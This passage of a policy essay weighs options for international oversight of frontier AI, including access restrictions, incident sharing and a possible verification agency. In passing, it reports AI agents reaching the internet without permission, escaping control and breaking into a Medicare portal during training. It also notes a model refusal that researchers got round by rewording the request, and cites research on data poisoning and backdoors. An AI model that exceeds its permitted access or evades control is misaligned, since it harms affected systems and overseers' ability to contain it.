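Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that when the institutes met in Seoul in July, delegates asked the US government to share relevant information before taking similar action again. Since fellow members had to ask the United States for this information, the Network was evidently not supplying it.

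### Britain loses its place in the queue

AISI's special position was less secure than it looked in April. TNW reported that the Financial Times had called Mythos 5.1 the first major model a developer had withheld from the institute before launch. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

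Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports an American official's explanation that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. On this account, Washington was asking to see the models first, not to deny Britain access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But if the American review of a model lasts until launch day, Britain can test that model only once it is already in use.

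Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a worrying precedent and argued that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. These views are compatible, since Washington may well be able to keep foreign testers out but may lose access to the better tester if it does.

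*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. That leaves developers free to share models with AISI again, but AISI still has no right to access them, and the White House could renew its request.

### Should more defenders have access?

The argument for restricting access is that a model that finds a flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. If the makers of common software get the model first, they can repair their products before attackers catch up, and their customers benefit without using the model. For example, a hospital does not need Mythos if the company behind its booking system has used it and the hospital installs the fixes. The 10,000 flaws give this argument some support, though customers benefit only once the flaws are fixed.

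Shared warnings help much less with software that few people use. No American partner is likely to examine a program that a Portuguese hospital's staff wrote ten years ago, or a small country's tax system. Someone in those countries would need access to the model, or to a trusted body that could run it for them.

More than 50 security leaders asked Washington to lift the June ban, arguing that it hampered efforts to stop attacks, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had read the research paper behind the ban because Anthropic asked for her assessment. According to her account in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers gave several models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security issues, so they asked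 the models to fix the code instead. A filter that blocked that request would probably also block programmers fixing their own code.

How long a restriction helps depends on how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. If open-weight models stayed about five months behind, as in AISI's earlier comparison, anyone could have downloaded a rough equivalent of April's Mythos around the time ENISA began its tests.

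A short head start for defenders therefore seems worth having, but only if they can use it before it runs out. Slow negotiations and sudden bans waste that time. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), a group of US senators asked the administration to explain the public standards it uses to limit access. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of depending on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have given Britain or Germany grounds for complaint in June, although a government that cites national security can usually avoid keeping a promise. The paper also advises continued spending on basic security, which no foreign government can withdraw.

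### What companies tell each other

Some developers share warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says its channel for sharing information covers three kinds: weaknesses in models, such as new ways around their safeguards; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal a model; and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons.

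Felstead (2025) observes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very little is public about how this channel works. Outsiders cannot tell how often or how quickly the companies use it. Felstead also argues that competition law discourages cooperation, because rivals who agree to delay a product may look like a cartel even when their reason is safety. A warning about a new way to evade safeguards probably carries much less legal risk than an agreement to pause development.

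Governments cannot rely on the Forum for warnings because it has no role in mandatory reporting. Its 2025 member list also omits Hugging Face and the Chinese developers. The companies' private contacts did not visibly speed up the response in the summer of 2026. Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and a private warning then might have led Anthropic to search two months sooner.

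### The United States and China

Rival governments share the least information, even though misunderstandings between them are the most dangerous. If an American developer's AI agents escaped its control and got into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the NSA. A quick message saying whose agents they were, and that the company was shutting them down, could prevent retaliation without revealing how the agents got in.

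The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue after a summit with China in September 2026, Axios reported. On 8 September, American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying US models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the outputs, according to NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). A channel can still work between governments that distrust each other if both sides answer messages and each believes at least some of what it hears. China might well doubt an American message that a break-in was an accident, especially without logs to support it.

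Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Without a written text, the two governments could later disagree about which decisions the agreement covered, or whether they had made it at all.

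## Should there be a stronger international body?

Intelligence alliances and private agreements with developers leave most states dependent on others for warnings. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a broader proposal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, at UN headquarters in New York. Twenty-two political leaders, including Stubb and Støre, initially endorsed it.

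In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders make three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds of dangerous capability.

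The endorsers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Half of the Network's ten members are therefore on the list, but the United States, China, Britain and France are not. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The cautious verb "explore" also let leaders sign without agreeing on what the institution would do.

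### What has followed

On the day of the launch, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly created in 2025, published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in and the risk of losing control of AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) says the brief warned that current safeguards are "unravelling". WAM (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the brief and the Call and urged states to explore the proposed institution.

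The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is not that institution, because its work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). It can tell governments that safeguards are failing, but leaves them to decide what to do. Its findings feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began in Geneva in July 2026, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*.

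In a separate French initiative, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants in Paris on 9 November, and the meeting ended with a Paris Call for AI safety and security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with four civil-society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the initial signatories. Britain, Japan and the United States were also absent from the list, although the British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

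The Paris signatories went into more detail than the leaders did in September. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models that draws on the Network's work, and a public repository for non-sensitive results, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers agreed to have a way to stop their models and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments agreed to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The signatories will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. But Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* notes that the text has no penalties or binding deadlines, and gives no international authority the power to order a halt.

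Britain, which signed neither text at its launch, wants to use the G20, a group of large economies. It takes over the group's presidency from the United States in December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027. The compact would rest on human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on companies, and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. AISI said in a letter, which Burnham cited to MPs, that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*.

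Few people know what form the compact will take. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, Burnham is expected to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks.

### What governments and companies want

The main positions came out on 23 September, when France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States offers its allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology.

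The United States opposes new global structures, whereas China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to exclusive ones. He wants every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, and he warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces others to take sides. He recommended open-source models, which are China's speciality. A universal body might meet the Chinese objection, though Fu did not commit China to allowing inspections of its laboratories.

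The September signatories, who did not ask for a slowdown, start from the fact that the risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation, and that governments must keep looking for ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, Gizmodo reports. A week earlier Anthropic had said that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and systems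 that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for shared ways of measuring capabilities and risks, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about concentration. According to Xinhua, he said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wants open-source tools to spread control more widely. A strict international licence could concentrate control if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

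Lower-income states have reason to fear both the technology and exclusion from it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, told the UN that "today's hesitation" must not lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". Kenya and South Africa were the only African states to endorse the Call for Control at its launch, and Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting. The Call's demand for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region matters most to countries like these. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, warned of communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind", as quoted by the United Nations. An agency that inspected models in California and sent poorer members a summary would do little to reduce that dependence.

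### What such a body could do

"A stronger body" could mean an organisation with any of several functions, and each has a different precedent.

Scientific assessment is the furthest along, since the UN panel already does it. The closest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research for governments. A full IPCC assessment takes years, and governments approve its summary line by line. The AI panel is much quicker, and published its September brief about two months after Hugging Face announced the break-in. However, developers hold much of the evidence about frontier models, whereas climate scientists can collect data with their own thermometers and satellites. Guterres encouraged the laboratories and the AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, but the panel cannot compel them to.

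According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), Burnham's approach to standards follows the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home. This could let governments set standards without a treaty. But bank supervisors already had legal powers over banks and could set numerical rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Most governments have no comparable powers over frontier AI developers, and there is no agreed numerical measure of how safe a model is.

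Verification means checking that states and companies keep their promises. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check a state's records of its nuclear material against what they find on site. Uranium and plutonium suit this method because they are physical and hard to make. A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without anything going missing from the inventory.

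Computing power is the closest equivalent to nuclear material. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Inspectors would therefore have relatively few places to visit. They could count the chips in a data centre, but the count would not show whether the chips were training a dangerous model or serving customers.

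The nuclear comparison also fails politically. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the facilities they choose to. An AI agency with the same rules would thoroughly inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya but barely inspect the United States and China.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), through which hundreds of CSIRTs and company teams exchange warnings, is a precedent for incident response. A team that learns of a malicious internet address can search its own logs for it and block it the same day. But after a control incident, the victim's team also needs the developer's logs, and there may be no patch to share, because the fault lies in how an AI model tends to behave. Politics also affects technical networks such as FIRST, which suspended the Chinese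 company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls.

The remaining function, convening states at a capability threshold, resembles the World Health Organization's role in an epidemic. A state must notify the organisation of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the director-general can then call an emergency committee. The analogy is limited because doctors in several countries may notice an outbreak, while a company may be the only one to know that its model crossed a threshold in a private test.

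The threshold would be hard to define. Suppose governments had agreed to meet whenever a model scored 95% on the school maths test in the Network's pilot. The American team's result of 96.4% would have triggered a meeting and the British team's 94.8% would not, although both teams tested the same model. Governments could instead base the threshold on the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to check, but that threshold would go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a developer could reach the same ability with a ninth of the threshold amount, without triggering a meeting.

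### Four designs

Governments could extend the Network gradually. The Paris signatories have in effect started by building their evaluation framework on its work. Members might next recognise each other's results, agree on a procedure for urgent joint tests, and admit more countries. None of this requires a treaty, and the United States is already a member. But the Network now confines itself to measurement, and any wider role would need the consent of a US government that dislikes global governance.

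Countries could also pool research. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's, proposes joint work on prompt injection, the connections between agents and their tools, and data poisoning. Countries would share test environments, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and reference designs for secure systems, and talk regularly with companies. The G7 and the OECD would lead, with help from the Network's institutes.

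It makes sense for countries to pool their research on problems such as data poisoning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that manipulating only 0.1% of a model's pre-training data is enough to poison it effectively. Microsoft's AI Red Team has explored ways to detect backdoors in finished models, but these techniques do not yet work reliably on every model. If one team solved the problem, every country that uses open-weight models could benefit.

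A more ambitious version would also pool the means to build models. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), Bengio and several research institutes have published a blueprint for countries to develop advanced AI together by combining computing infrastructure, data and talent. This would directly address dependence on American companies, but it would need an enormous budget.

A verification agency would be the most powerful design. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which rivals accept the same limits and check each other's compliance. Only this design could support a coordinated slowdown of the kind OpenAI described, because a company or state that slows down needs to know that its competitors have done the same.

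The United States could also lead a group of allies. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Washington had barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models three days before the summit began. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued there that access was in the "mutual interest" because the EU and US financial systems are connected, The National (2026) reports. Such a group would help defenders in member countries, but it would not oversee American developers.

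The designs differ in which of the usual objections they can survive.

| | Extended Network | Pooled research | Verification agency | US-led group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal | Unlikely while the work stays technical | Others can proceed alone | Probably fatal for now | Does not arise |
| Weak verification | Can compare tests, not enforce promises | Matters little | The main weakness | Partners rely on American findings |
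| Leaks | Small if members share only methods | Moderate, since attack research is dangerous | Large | Limited by a small membership |
| Capture | Any large member can block a consensus | Companies supply models and expertise | Large states decide who faces inspection | One state controls access |
| Slowness | Can start now | Can start now, but results take time | Years | Months, but access can end overnight |

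### The objections and the replies

American refusal is the most immediate obstacle. Supporters of a stronger body reply that other countries can start without the United States. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the approach would have to resemble a "coalition of the willing", and another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Such a coalition would have some leverage, because developers want to sell in Europe, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the EU can already demand access to models. But it would have little leverage over a model that is never sold, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

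The coalition could also let the United States join particular projects. The United States still works with the Network, and its Treasury secretary came to Paris. It would have to commit to much less under Amodei's proposed ban on AI-developed biological weapons than under a general regulator. But detecting violations would still be a problem, even with a narrow ban.

Proponents of a stronger international body mostly concede that the tools it would need do not exist, and they want governments to pay for them. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nuclear inspection also began with gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA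 learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from it, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. An AI agency could likewise begin with claims it can check, such as a developer's claim that it ran the agreed tests on the version it released. Harder claims, such as that a developer has no secret training runs, would have to wait until someone finds a way to test them.

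A larger membership also makes leaks more likely. If each government had an independent 1% chance of leaking a particular secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten governments and about 86% with all 193 UN members. The Paris signatories address this risk by publishing only results that are not sensitive. A body could also give every state the warning and the defensive advice, but show the attack method only to a few vetted specialists. This would reduce the danger, but it would recreate the inner circle that excluded states already resent within the new institution.

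Companies or states could capture a stronger international body. Developers know the most about their models, and they helped to shape the Paris Call. According to Diario Huarpe, they still largely control how evaluations are run, because they argue that too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. Reuters reports that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. An evaluation body that had to borrow machines from those companies would find it awkward to criticise them.

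The proponents want independent evaluation with guaranteed access, and the four civil-society signatories in Paris give outsiders at least a place in the process. Giving a body public funding and its own computers would do more, but neither would protect it if a large member withdrew its money or its models. The US-led design has no protection against this, as the June ban showed.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want stricter rules. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that the EU and the United States could act today by enforcing existing AI and hacking laws. Aguirre wants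 every country to introduce licences immediately, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself.

The record so far supports them on speed. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. As that deadline approached, governments had produced declarations and plans for further talks. The Manchester summit will take place 14 months after the Call for Control. If AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time held, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete would grow about eightfold over those 14 months. The IAEA was founded three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the same rate over that period would produce nearly 500-fold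 growth. The second figure is not a forecast, but it shows how badly a normal diplomatic timetable fits the problem.

Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. Supporters of an international body can also answer that national enforcement and negotiation are compatible, and that national law alone leaves gaps. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal during the American company's internal training run, which an Australian licence would not have covered.

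Governments could close part of that gap before they agree on an agency. A short agreement could require each country to make its developers promptly tell foreign victims when an AI agent has entered their systems. It would not require inspectors, a capability threshold or the disclosure of model weights. It would need the United States to take part, because most of the developers are there, and the US government would have to decide whether it considers a duty to warn allies a form of global governance.
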